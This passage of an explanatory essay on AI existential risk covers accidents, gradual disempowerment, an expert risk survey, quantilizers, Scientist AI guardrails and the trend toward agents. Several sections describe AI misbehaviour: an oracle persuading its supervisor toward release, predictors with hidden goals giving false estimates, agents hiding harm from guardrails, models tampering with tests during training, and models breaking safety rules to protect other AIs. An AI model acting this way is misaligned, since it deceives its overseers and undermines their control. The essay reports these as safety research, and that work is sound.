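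Misuse may also become dangerous earlier than autonomous AI does, because it requires only that the AI be capable. Even if AI that can reliably plan over the long term is decades away, the danger from misuse could arrive sooner.

### Accidents in critical systems

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to predict demand, and control software adjusts the supply to match. During an unusual storm, conditions differ from anything in the training data, and the prediction is badly wrong. The software acts on it within seconds and causes a blackout. Neighbouring companies use similar systems, which make similar mistakes, and the blackout spreads across a border. Water pumps stop, and hospitals have power only until their generators run out of fuel.

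The damage depends heavily on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose 100 companies each have a system with a 1% chance of failing in such a storm. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 100 fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If all the companies use copies of one model, and the copies fail on the same inputs, the probability is 1%. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Relying on one model therefore replaces many small accidents with a rare large one, even if the model has no goals of its own.

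Accidents can also start with a developer. The Center for AI Safety warns that organisations could accidentally leak a powerful system to the public or have it stolen. A leak may be harmless in itself, but it would make the system available to people who want to misuse it. The Center also advises against letting AI oversee critical infrastructure unless it has been proved safe. This advice is about "rogue" AI, but it is just as sensible for AI that is merely unreliable. Accurate predictors can also cause harm when their predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one by leading depositors to withdraw their money.

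Carlsmith's claim holds up best for accidents. Operators will notice a continental blackout, and they can disconnect the AI system and run the grid by hand. Engineers can then study the fault without worrying that the system will behave better while they watch. Even an incoherent system, whose errors serve no consistent aim, won't try to defeat the repair.

Containment depends on some human preparation. Operators must remember how to run the grid without the system, which becomes less likely the longer it works well. People also need enough time to respond. If an AI system in a nuclear early-warning network mistook a satellite launch for an attack, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. If they did, the country they hit would retaliate in turn, and the war would continue without any further action by the AI.

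Most accidents would therefore probably cause a recoverable catastrophe at worst. An accident that started a nuclear war could do far more harm, although people's decisions would then cause most of it. Accidents probably add much more to expected harm than to b.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Power is spread as widely as it is today partly because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thinking and consent. People can strike, buy from somebody else, or vote a government out. These checks may weaken as AI replaces what people contribute.

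Suppose a government gets its revenue from taxes on people's work and relies on human police and officials. Over 30 years, automated companies come to provide most of the revenue, machines take over most of the policing, and software decides most applications for permits and benefits. Each change saves money, and no minister intends to weaken democracy. By the end, a general strike would do little to reduce the government's revenue or disrupt its work. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

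Competition can cause all of this even if nobody wants the outcome. A company that keeps expensive human staff loses customers to one that doesn't, and a state that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) observed that developers were rolling out machine learning about as fast as one would expect from ordinary economic incentives, and took this as a sign that nobody was coordinating the pace.

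The post also notes that the people inside a system generally can't influence it or shut it down. A single court clerk, for example, has never been able to halt the justice system. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing a collective check, which works only when many people refuse together. Its loss is hard to notice because no individual loses a power they held alone.

Carlsmith's claim is weak here as well. People would have no single failure to notice, since costs fall and services may improve at every step. They would also have no single system to switch off, and switching all of them off could stop food deliveries and close hospitals. Reversing the process would require laws and budgets from the same institutions that had stopped responding to people. Companies and officials who benefited would probably resist, so this route to catastrophe could involve human adversaries even if it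 began without them.

There are several reasons to doubt that the process would end in catastrophe:

- Some people would still own the companies and hold the offices. On this view, power would become concentrated, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. Competition may constrain owners as well, however, since an owner who pays to keep people in charge could lose to one who doesn't. If a few owners did keep permanent control, the result could resemble a successful seizure of power without any plot.
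- Political rights don't depend entirely on being useful. Retired people vote and collect pensions although they no longer work, but they live in societies that still need workers. Governments that live on oil revenue have often been less accountable to their citizens than governments that depend on taxes. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. Losing economic influence seems to put democracy at risk without making its end inevitable.
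- AI without goals may not be able to replace enough people. A question-answerer can replace an analyst, but it can't make an arrest or run a factory. Institutions that needed almost nobody would probably use systems that act for long periods, and many forecasters would call those goal-directed.

The last objection affects where gradual disempowerment belongs in the formula. If the systems count as goal-directed, the risk belongs in g × a, even though none of them has to be misaligned or seek power. Carlsmith's estimate covers only misaligned power-seeking, so it excludes this risk in either case. A forecaster who takes the value of a from that estimate and sets b near zero because "tools are safe" has left out gradual disempowerment altogether.

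AI without goals of its own could still cause an existential catastrophe, because people could permanently lose control of the future even if nobody died. The most doubtful part of this argument is that the loss would be permanent. Societies have recovered political rights after losing them, although the people who won them back could usually still withhold their labour or military service.

### Damage that accumulates

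The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Institutions stop working in this scenario, whereas in gradual disempowerment they might work extremely well without us.

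For example, cloned voices could make people distrust phone calls from their own bank, and fabricated videos could make them distrust the news. Job losses might embitter politics, and repeated cyberattacks might use up public budgets. None of these harms would be close to an existential catastrophe. But if a severe pandemic then began, many people might not believe the health authorities, hospital computers might be out of action, and governments might be unable to agree on a response. AI would have helped to remove the defences against the pandemic, even though it didn't cause it.

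The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose a severe global shock has a 1% chance of happening each year. Over 50 years, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If society then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering, the probability of irreversible collapse is about 0.04%. If accumulated damage from AI raises that chance to 1 in 100, the probability of collapse rises to about 0.4%. AI would have multiplied the risk by ten without causing any of the shocks, but the risk would still be small. This route would account for most of b only if the damage made recovery far less likely than history suggests it is.

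Carlsmith's claim fits the individual harms fairly well, since a bank can add checks after a wave of fraud and newspapers can verify videos. It fits the combined harm less well, because no agency is responsible for adding up the damage to trust, jobs and public budgets. But people also learn from small harms how to defend themselves, and if societies adapt faster than new harms appear, the damage doesn't accumulate. The argument therefore depends on the relative speed of damage and adaptation, which nobody can currently measure well.

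If a natural pandemic destroyed a society that AI had weakened, forecasters would disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe. A p(doom) estimate that includes only direct causes leaves out most accumulative risk.

### What 272 experts estimated

A study from the MIT AI Risk Initiative gives figures for many of these harms. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert assessed those they had relevant knowledge of. For each risk, the expert divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. The experts did this for a "business as usual" future and for one with "pragmatic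 mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a loss of more than $100 billion would be enough even if nobody died. $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, and a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000.

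This threshold is far below extinction. The top level includes extinction and permanent authoritarian rule, but the published figures don't separate them from a very expensive cyberattack, so none of the figures is an estimate of p(doom).

Press coverage can make risk estimates easy to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". A reader could take 20% to be the probability of millions of deaths, but the experts did not estimate that probability separately.

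| Risk | Kind of risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Mixed: misuse, misalignment or failure | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Structural | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with ours | Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
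| Competition between developers or states | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% is the sum of the 9% that remained with mitigations and the reported fall of 8 percentage points. The differences between the business-as-usual figures are too small to support a ranking. For example, the 95% confidence interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation.

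So the experts considered very large harm from misuse or concentrated power about as likely as very large harm from AI with its own goals. This doesn't show that b is about as large as a, because the study classified risks by cause, not by whether the AI was goal-directed. Misuse could include a criminal using an autonomous agent for a cyberattack. The misalignment category is also broad. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it as AI that acts against ethical standards or human goals, which a system could do without stable goals.

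The low threshold probably also makes the causes look more alike. Ordinary criminals with good tools might do $100 billion of damage. Killing everyone or ruling permanently is much harder if anyone can still fight back, so an adversary that keeps adapting matters more at that level. The figures are good evidence that AI without goals of its own could do enormous harm, but weak evidence about how often that harm would be existential.

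The experts disagreed about goals much as the people Field surveyed did. According to an AI-generated summary of their comments on the misalignment category, some thought such an event unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current kinds of AI. One expert attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model.

The table doesn't clearly show that mitigations reduce harms more when there is no machine adversary, as we might expect if those harms were generally easier to contain. With mitigations, the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals falls by nearly half, the estimate for power centralisation by about two-fifths, and the estimate for competition by more than half. This is only a rough test of Carlsmith's claim. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in one sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.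 Risks that start higher also have more room to fall.

The figures may be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and they rated only risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The different threshold must explain part of the gap, and the different forecasters may explain some of the rest, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

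The figures also cannot be combined into a single probability. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm, and those probabilities add up to at least 180%. Treating the risks as independent would give a probability of at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, that one or more of them causes such harm. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against any such total because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

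Estimates also depend on the period they cover, because some risks take longer to develop than others. An attack or an accident could easily happen by 2030, but it may take decades for institutions to stop needing people, or for slow damage to weaken a society's ability to recover. Either of these slower risks could be unlikely within five years and still be likely by 2100.

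## Designs that limit goal pursuit, and the bounds on harm proved for them

For a few AI designs, researchers have proved an upper limit on expected harm under stated assumptions, whereas expert estimates of harm rest on judgement. Some of these designs weaken the AI's pursuit of a goal, which should lower *a*, the probability of catastrophe with goal-directed AI. Others are meant to have no goal, so that *b* applies instead.

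### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to systems that maximise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, which might crash the market in the process because nobody included crashes in its utility function.

A quantilizer has a utility function and a base distribution D, which gives each action the probability that some trusted source, such as a human trader, would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top fraction q, measured by their probability under D. Then it picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to D. If q is 1, it imitates the trader. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the trader has some chance of taking.

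Suppose the trader has 100 strategies and is equally likely to use any of them. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the best ten and uses each with probability 1/10 instead of 1/100. No strategy becomes more than ten times as likely as it was. In general, if Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action x, then Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q.

The bound on harm follows in one line. Let c(x) be any cost of action x that is never negative. Then:

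**Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (D(x)/q)c(x) = (1/q) × Σ D(x)c(x)**

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of letting the trusted source act, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted source's. The bound holds even if nobody knows what c is. If c is the number of deaths, for example, the bound limits the expected number of deaths.

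Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more expected utility while respecting the same limit for every possible cost. A strategy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would break the limit if that action carried all the cost. The best remaining strategy makes the top-ranked actions as likely as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

For example, suppose that a human expert doing some task would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, and that q = 0.01.

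- Risk per use: at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.
- Risk over 1,000 independent uses at that ceiling: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%, or about 10%.

The human expert's risk over the same 1,000 tasks would be about 0.1%. The quantilizer reaches its ceiling only if every catastrophic action is in the top 1%. If catastrophic actions were spread evenly through the ranking, its risk would equal the human's. A maximiser has no such ceiling, because it would take the catastrophic action every time if that action ranked first.

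The satisficer in Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example accepted any good enough outcome, but it still tended to survive because it gave all those outcomes equal weight. A quantilizer weights them by D. If D is based on human employees, who almost never try to lock their managers out of the building's computers, the quantilizer will rarely try it either, even if its utility function ranks the idea highly. MIRI adds that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, because that would be good enough, whereas a quantilizer would avoid this as long as such delegation is rare under D.

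### Where the quantilizer's bound gives out

The bound depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Recordings of people are the obvious source, but they can't show that a risk is very small. If 3,000 recordings contain no catastrophe, we can be about 95% confident that the human rate is below 1 in 1,000. With q = 0.01, that limits the risk of catastrophe only to 10% per use, which is far too high for anything that could kill everybody.

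Unseen benefits can hide the harm in ordinary behavior. Suppose half of a doctor's ordinary decisions have a hidden benefit worth 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. These cancel out, so the doctor looks harmless on average. A quantilizer that ranks decisions by something else could choose only the harmful half. The theorem still holds because the doctor's expected harm, without subtracting benefits, was 50, but anyone who judged the doctor by the average would have put it at zero.

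*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which strategy has the best guarantee in different situations, assuming that the hidden effects of the demonstrated behaviour are not too bad on average. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, a quantilizer is best. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either pure imitation or pure optimisation is better. If they have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats the last case as the apt model for a fully general, autonomous system, since even ordinary actions can have enormous consequences later. Imitating people is safe in this sense, but the resulting system would work faster than people without having better judgement.

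Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple environments where the reward given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the designer wanted a car to reach a finish line quickly, but the system was rewarded for how far right the car was. In all three environments, a system trained to maximise the given reward exploited the difference and did badly at the real task, while the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at Hopper, which involves moving a one-legged robot, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball. The trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal one, which may explain some of the shortfall.

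Repeated use weakens the bound, and it can do so much faster than in the calculation above, which assumed that each catastrophe comes from a single choice. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and a human would take each step independently one time in 100, and so complete the plan one time in a million. If each step makes up the top-scoring 1% of actions at its turn, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is certain to complete the plan. It makes each step 100 times as likely, so the whole plan becomes 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely.

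The system could avoid this by quantilizing once over whole sequences of actions, which brings the ceiling back to 1 in 10,000. But it would lose most of its advantage, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 1,000 unrelated decisions, and even the best 1% of sequences are only slightly better per decision than the average one. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent. The three-step plan seems to violate that assumption, because its steps do harm only in combination.

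### Short-sighted systems

A designer can also weaken a goal by making the system myopic, so that it considers only outcomes within a limited horizon. In the small shutdown case, the bias towards staying on came from a later choice, so a system that gives later outcomes no weight would not have that bias.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents myopic training as more promising than limiting how hard a system optimises. It predicts that weaker optimisation would hurt performance everywhere by restricting all of an agent's planning. In myopic training, developers make no updates based on outcomes beyond a set time horizon, so training doesn't reward elaborate long-term schemes, and performance on short tasks need not suffer.

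Someone still has to consider the future. One solution is approval feedback, in which an overseer scores each step by how promising it looks. For example, a programming agent might first write tests and then write code to pass them. Rewarding it for passing at the end gives it a reason to write easy tests. Basing the reward for the tests only on the overseer's opinion of them removes that reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kind of training avoided multi-step cheating, including in a test-driven programming task.

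These experiments are encouraging, but they don't prove a bound on harm. The agent's long-term plans can only be about as good as the overseer's foresight. Removing the incentive for long-term goals also doesn't guarantee that a system has none, since it may have picked some up elsewhere, such as from human text.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances. Their Scientist AI design would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would have very few affordances because it could only output probabilities. They restrict both goals and affordances in case one safeguard fails.

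The system's world model generates causal theories that explain the data. Its inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight is its prior probability, which halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, multiplied by how well the theory predicts the data. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are the theories' posterior probabilities.

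Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why such a predictor should lack a goal:

- Given the data and the prior, every consistent question has exactly one correct probability. A fully trained system has no freedom to choose an answer for the sake of its effects.
- Training changes only the system's own parameters, using a fixed set of data. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, can get more reward by changing its surroundings.
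- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a lasting goal.
- It treats "someone wrote X" as an observation, and whether X is true as a separate question. A system that imitates text may copy the writers' lies and motives, while this one is supposed to explain them.

The first reason holds only for perfect training. A real neural network will only approximate the right answers, and nobody has yet shown that the proposed training methods work at the scale of the largest models. Most of the reasons Bengio and colleagues give also don't apply to their short-term plan, which is to build on existing language models that have already been trained on human text and often with reinforcement learning.

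As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action does harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and the patch has a 20% chance of disabling a hospital's computers under the first and no chance under the second. The average is 10%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the patch. An ordinary neural network could fit the data just as well using only the second theory, and it would then estimate the risk as zero and approve the patch.

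### The Bayesian bound on harm

An average of the theories' risk estimates can still be too low when the correct theory is in the minority. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. The true risk can therefore be no higher than the most pessimistic member's estimate. But with enough theories, at least one will predict disaster from almost any action, so a guardrail that always used the highest estimate would block nearly every action.

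Their compromise is to use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The numbers here are invented:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 0.045 |
| 3 | 1% | 100% | 0.01 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 5.6%. Theory 2 has the highest product, so the cautious estimate is 50%.

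The theorem requires that the true theory be among those considered and have a prior probability above zero. There may be infinitely many theories, but they must all be different, and it must be possible to number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The observations must be independent draws from the same distribution. Under these conditions, the true theory almost surely comes to have the highest posterior probability and keeps it. From then on, the cautious estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

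The cautious theory has the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior probability is no larger than the true theory's, its predicted harm must be at least as large.

If Theory 3 in the table were true, the cautious estimate of 50% would be too low, since harm would be certain. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it applies only once Theory 3 has overtaken the others, and it gives no limit on how many observations that takes. It also assumes that observations are independent, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues also prove bounds for dependent data, but these hold only with some probability, and a higher probability generally means a looser bound.

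These bounds leave other problems open. Someone must still supply data about what counts as harm, and a computer must approximate the posterior well enough. An agent might also tamper with the evidence by steering towards states in which harm occurs but nobody records it.

A risk threshold that is acceptable for a single decision may be much too loose for a system that makes millions of them. If a guardrail approves a million independent actions, each with a true risk of harm of one in a million, the probability that at least one does harm is about 63%.

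### Goals that arise in training

These bounds assume that the predictor reports what it has calculated. Training might instead produce a network with its own goals, which would give false estimates when doing so advanced those goals.

Bengio and colleagues think the prior makes this unlikely. Adding a hidden agenda to a theory takes extra bits, and even 10 bits would reduce the theory's prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Scheming would also use up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. But the penalty for extra bits applies to the theories, and the network that does the calculating could go wrong even if none of the theories contained a hidden agenda. They say this threat needs more research.

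Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a formal argument from his group, addresses the network itself, a predictor that learns from statements labelled with their context to distinguish people's claims from facts. With a guardrail in place, such a predictor would be dangerous only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such coordinated errors are rare among the random networks from which training starts, and training does not directly reward them. Under assumptions about how training proceeds, it is therefore unlikely to produce a predictor whose remaining harm exceeds a chosen threshold.

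The conclusion depends on dangerous predictors being rare. The paper argues that they are, but its proof assumes it. Coordinated errors would be much more common if one fault could cause them all, as with the electricity companies that relied on a single model. Human text could be a source of such a fault. *AI Safety* suggests that models may have learned human drives from it, which could explain why some have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems when this did not help with the user's goal. Labelling statements with their context is meant to prevent this imitation, but whether it works in a large network has to be tested.

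### Predictions that change what they predict

When a forecast can bring about what it predicts, more than one forecast may be accurate. Suppose a government publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability of a petrol shortage. If the forecast is 5%, drivers behave normally and the probability is 5%. If it is 90%, they rush to fill their tanks and the probability is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give. A question may therefore not have a single correct answer unless it specifies what people will be told.

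The problem is worse if developers train a system to be accurate over the long run. This training would reward answers that make the world easier to predict, which would give the system a goal about the world.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, make a more pessimistic assumption. Their "oracle" is an AI that can affect the world only through its answers, but it aims to escape and has at least one answer that would eventually get it released. They mention informal role-playing experiments in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the supervisor surprisingly often. They propose rewarding the oracle only in trials where nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Their other remedy is to let it choose only from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe.

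Bengio and colleagues adapt the first remedy by having the user ask for the probability of a shortage on the assumption that the system's answer is deleted immediately. The reply would be 5%. The assumption must be consistent with what the system knows. If its data implied that people always read its answers, the assumption would have probability zero, the correct answer would be undefined, and the system could give any number. They suggest that a second copy of the system could check whether releasing the first one's answer would do harm.

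Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues raised a further difficulty in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Suppose somebody asks a text predictor for a research paper from 2040. If the predictor predicts that AI systems will write most papers by then, the accurate response is whatever such a system would write. If that system would be a dangerous agent, its output could reach us through a predictor that has no goals. Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary language model because it gives probabilities for statements instead of imitating their authors.

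### The cost in usefulness

Safety bounds only help if people use the systems they apply to. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 performs roughly as well as the best of 100 human attempts. Doing much better requires a much smaller q, which makes the guarantee much weaker. If the human risk is one in a million and q is also one in a million, the bound allows the quantilizer's risk to be as high as 100%. The design therefore offers the least protection when people want performance far above human level.

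A predictor has no such limit on its ability, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it could do much of the work people want agents for. In science, for example, it could suggest the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and humans could carry them out. This is plausible for drug discovery, where laboratory work is already slow, but less plausible for tasks that require thousands of quick decisions, such as defending a computer network. Putting the predictor in a loop that acts on its answers would speed up the work, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* explicitly leaves open the possibility that the combination would be an agent, and its guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the predictor.

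Companies that want agents could still use the predictor as a guardrail. *AI Safety* recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on one model's estimates. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find ways around it. A developer who followed this advice would have to build and run two state-of-the-art systems, while a less careful competitor would need only one.

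## Whether AI systems are becoming goal-directed

Designs like these reduce the danger only if developers use them, and the largest developers are building agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all using AI agents internally in early 2026, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can and tend to do. But what a company calls an agent may be only weakly or briefly goal-directed, so counting products is not enough to estimate g, the probability that the decisive systems are goal-directed. The estimate depends on what developers have reason to build and how their existing systems behave.

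### Why developers would build agents

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect APS systems. First, they would be useful. Running a business or a research project means choosing steps for what they lead to, changing the plan when something goes wrong, and understanding how other people will react. Second, the available techniques may favour them. Even if a non-agentic system could do a job, training one general system for many tasks might be cheaper than designing a tool for each. Third, planning may be a by-product of sophistication, whether or not anybody wants it. A system that answers hard questions has to work out what to look up and in what order, and a system that does this very well may be planning.

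Carlsmith also lists reasons to doubt that AI systems will become goal-directed. Translating text and predicting the shapes of proteins don't seem to require planning, and the same may be true of most valuable tasks. Specialised systems, like specialised workers, may need little understanding of the wider world, and the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that many such services could together replace a general agent. Developers also have a reason to avoid building agents if agents are dangerous or might deserve moral concern. Finally, Carlsmith noted that the AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked either planning or strategic awareness, which might have indicated what would be economically important later. Five years on, companies are using agents for their own work, which suggests that these abilities are economically important after all.

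He estimated an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems if building them becomes possible and affordable. The danger probably won't deter companies much, because a company that builds a risky agent gets most of the profit, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everybody else.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, adds a technical argument to the commercial one. The commercial argument is that agents are faster, so a trading program that waits for a person's approval loses to one that doesn't. The technical argument is that agents may be better even at the jobs we want tools for. An ordinary tool for reading medical scans learns from whatever scans its developers supply. A system that can also choose which scans to have labelled next, how long to study each one and which settings to use in training could learn more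 from the same budget. We judge these choices by their results, so training a system to make them well means training an agent.

The technical argument supports a high g only if we count very mild agents as goal-directed. A system that chooses which scan to study next mainly affects its own learning, and it doesn't need to understand what would happen if it gained power over people. In Carlsmith's terms, it is closer to AlphaGo than to an APS system. The commercial argument is more worrying because it gives companies a reason to let AI act in the world without supervision.

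In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that a superintelligent system could in theory answer questions without pursuing goals. They still expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in later supervision. They also warn that a system that gets fewer corrections relies more on its internal objectives.

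Falling computing costs would increase this pressure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. Suppose a task now takes $40 of computing and $10 of a person's time to check. After three years of fourfold declines, the computing would cost about 63 cents. If checking still cost $10, it would make up 94% of the total, up from 20%, and nearly all the remaining savings would come from removing the person. Companies will keep human checkers where mistakes are very expensive or the law requires a human signature, but many tasks are in neither category.

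### How a predictor becomes an agent

The scaffolding that turns a text predictor into an agent can be a short program:

1. A user writes the beginning of a document, such as an expert engineer's log of repairing a broken website.
2. The predictor continues the log with the command that such an expert would probably type.
3. The program runs that command on a real computer.
4. It adds the computer's response to the log and asks the predictor for the next entry.
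5. It repeats this until the log records that the website works.

The combination of predictor and program tends to choose commands that repair the website. If a command fails, the error message goes into the log and changes the next prediction. The log also serves as a memory, which the predictor lacks. If the user changes the first line so that the engineer is breaking into the website, the same combination will work towards the break-in, so one sentence may be enough to "retarget" it, in Turner and Tadepalli's terms.

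Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, set three conditions for functional agency. A system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree. For example, a language model has learned correlations between prompts and responses, while a self-driving car models the effects of its own steering. In practice, they say, an agent is a language model with access to tools, and simple agents working together can have more agency than any one of them alone.

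Functional agency is autonomy in *means*, the freedom to choose how to reach a goal that somebody else has set. Miehling and colleagues distinguish it from autonomy in *ends*, the ability to generate one's own goals. The program above supplies autonomy in means, but the goal comes from the user and disappears when the user closes the log.

A simple loop of this kind is often a poor agent. If each step is 99% likely to be right and one mistake ruins the job, a 500-step task succeeds only 0.7% of the time. The predictor also imitates typical authors, who may give up or make mistakes. Reinforcement learning deals with both problems by training on results. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic test scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Checking its work and retrying after a failure tend to raise the score, so the model does more of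 both.

This training rewards any attempt that passes the test. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a programming task and ten pass, six because the code works and four because the model tampered with the test. If the scoring doesn't distinguish between them, training reinforces all ten equally. The resulting agent is more persistent and has learned to pursue the score as well as the task.

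Theoretical work also suggests that a very good predictor would need little more to become an agent. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal general agent, which no computer could run exactly. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that a predictor could in principle handle most of the difficult parts of AIXI, so that adding explicit planning would yield a general agent. They consider it an open question how closely today's scaffolding and reinforcement learning approach this. If the step from predictor to agent is small, research on pure prediction, which Bengio and colleagues want for safety, would also make powerful agents easier to build.

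### Measuring goals and effort

The first tests of the 2024 definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* used small artificial worlds, where a researcher can write down the causal model and calculate how goal-directed a system is. This is much harder to do for a language model with internet access, so later researchers have measured narrower properties.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Their tasks involved gathering information about blocks, working out which ones to use, and building with them. They tested each model on the separate parts to find out what it could do, and predicted how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Roughly speaking, they then calculated:

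**Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)**

For example, if random choices would score 20, a model's abilities predict a score of 100, and it actually scores 80, its goal-directedness is 60/80, or 75%. A weak model that tries hard can therefore get a higher figure than a strong model that stops early. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. The figures were fairly consistent across tasks, and urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. This measures effort on an assigned task, so even a score of 100% would not be evidence of whether the model wanted anything once the task was over.

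In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for preferences that language models had not been given for a task. They repeatedly asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred, and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. Larger models had more coherent preferences. Cyclic preferences, like those in the earlier fruit-trading example, occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest models. When those models answered open-ended questions, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

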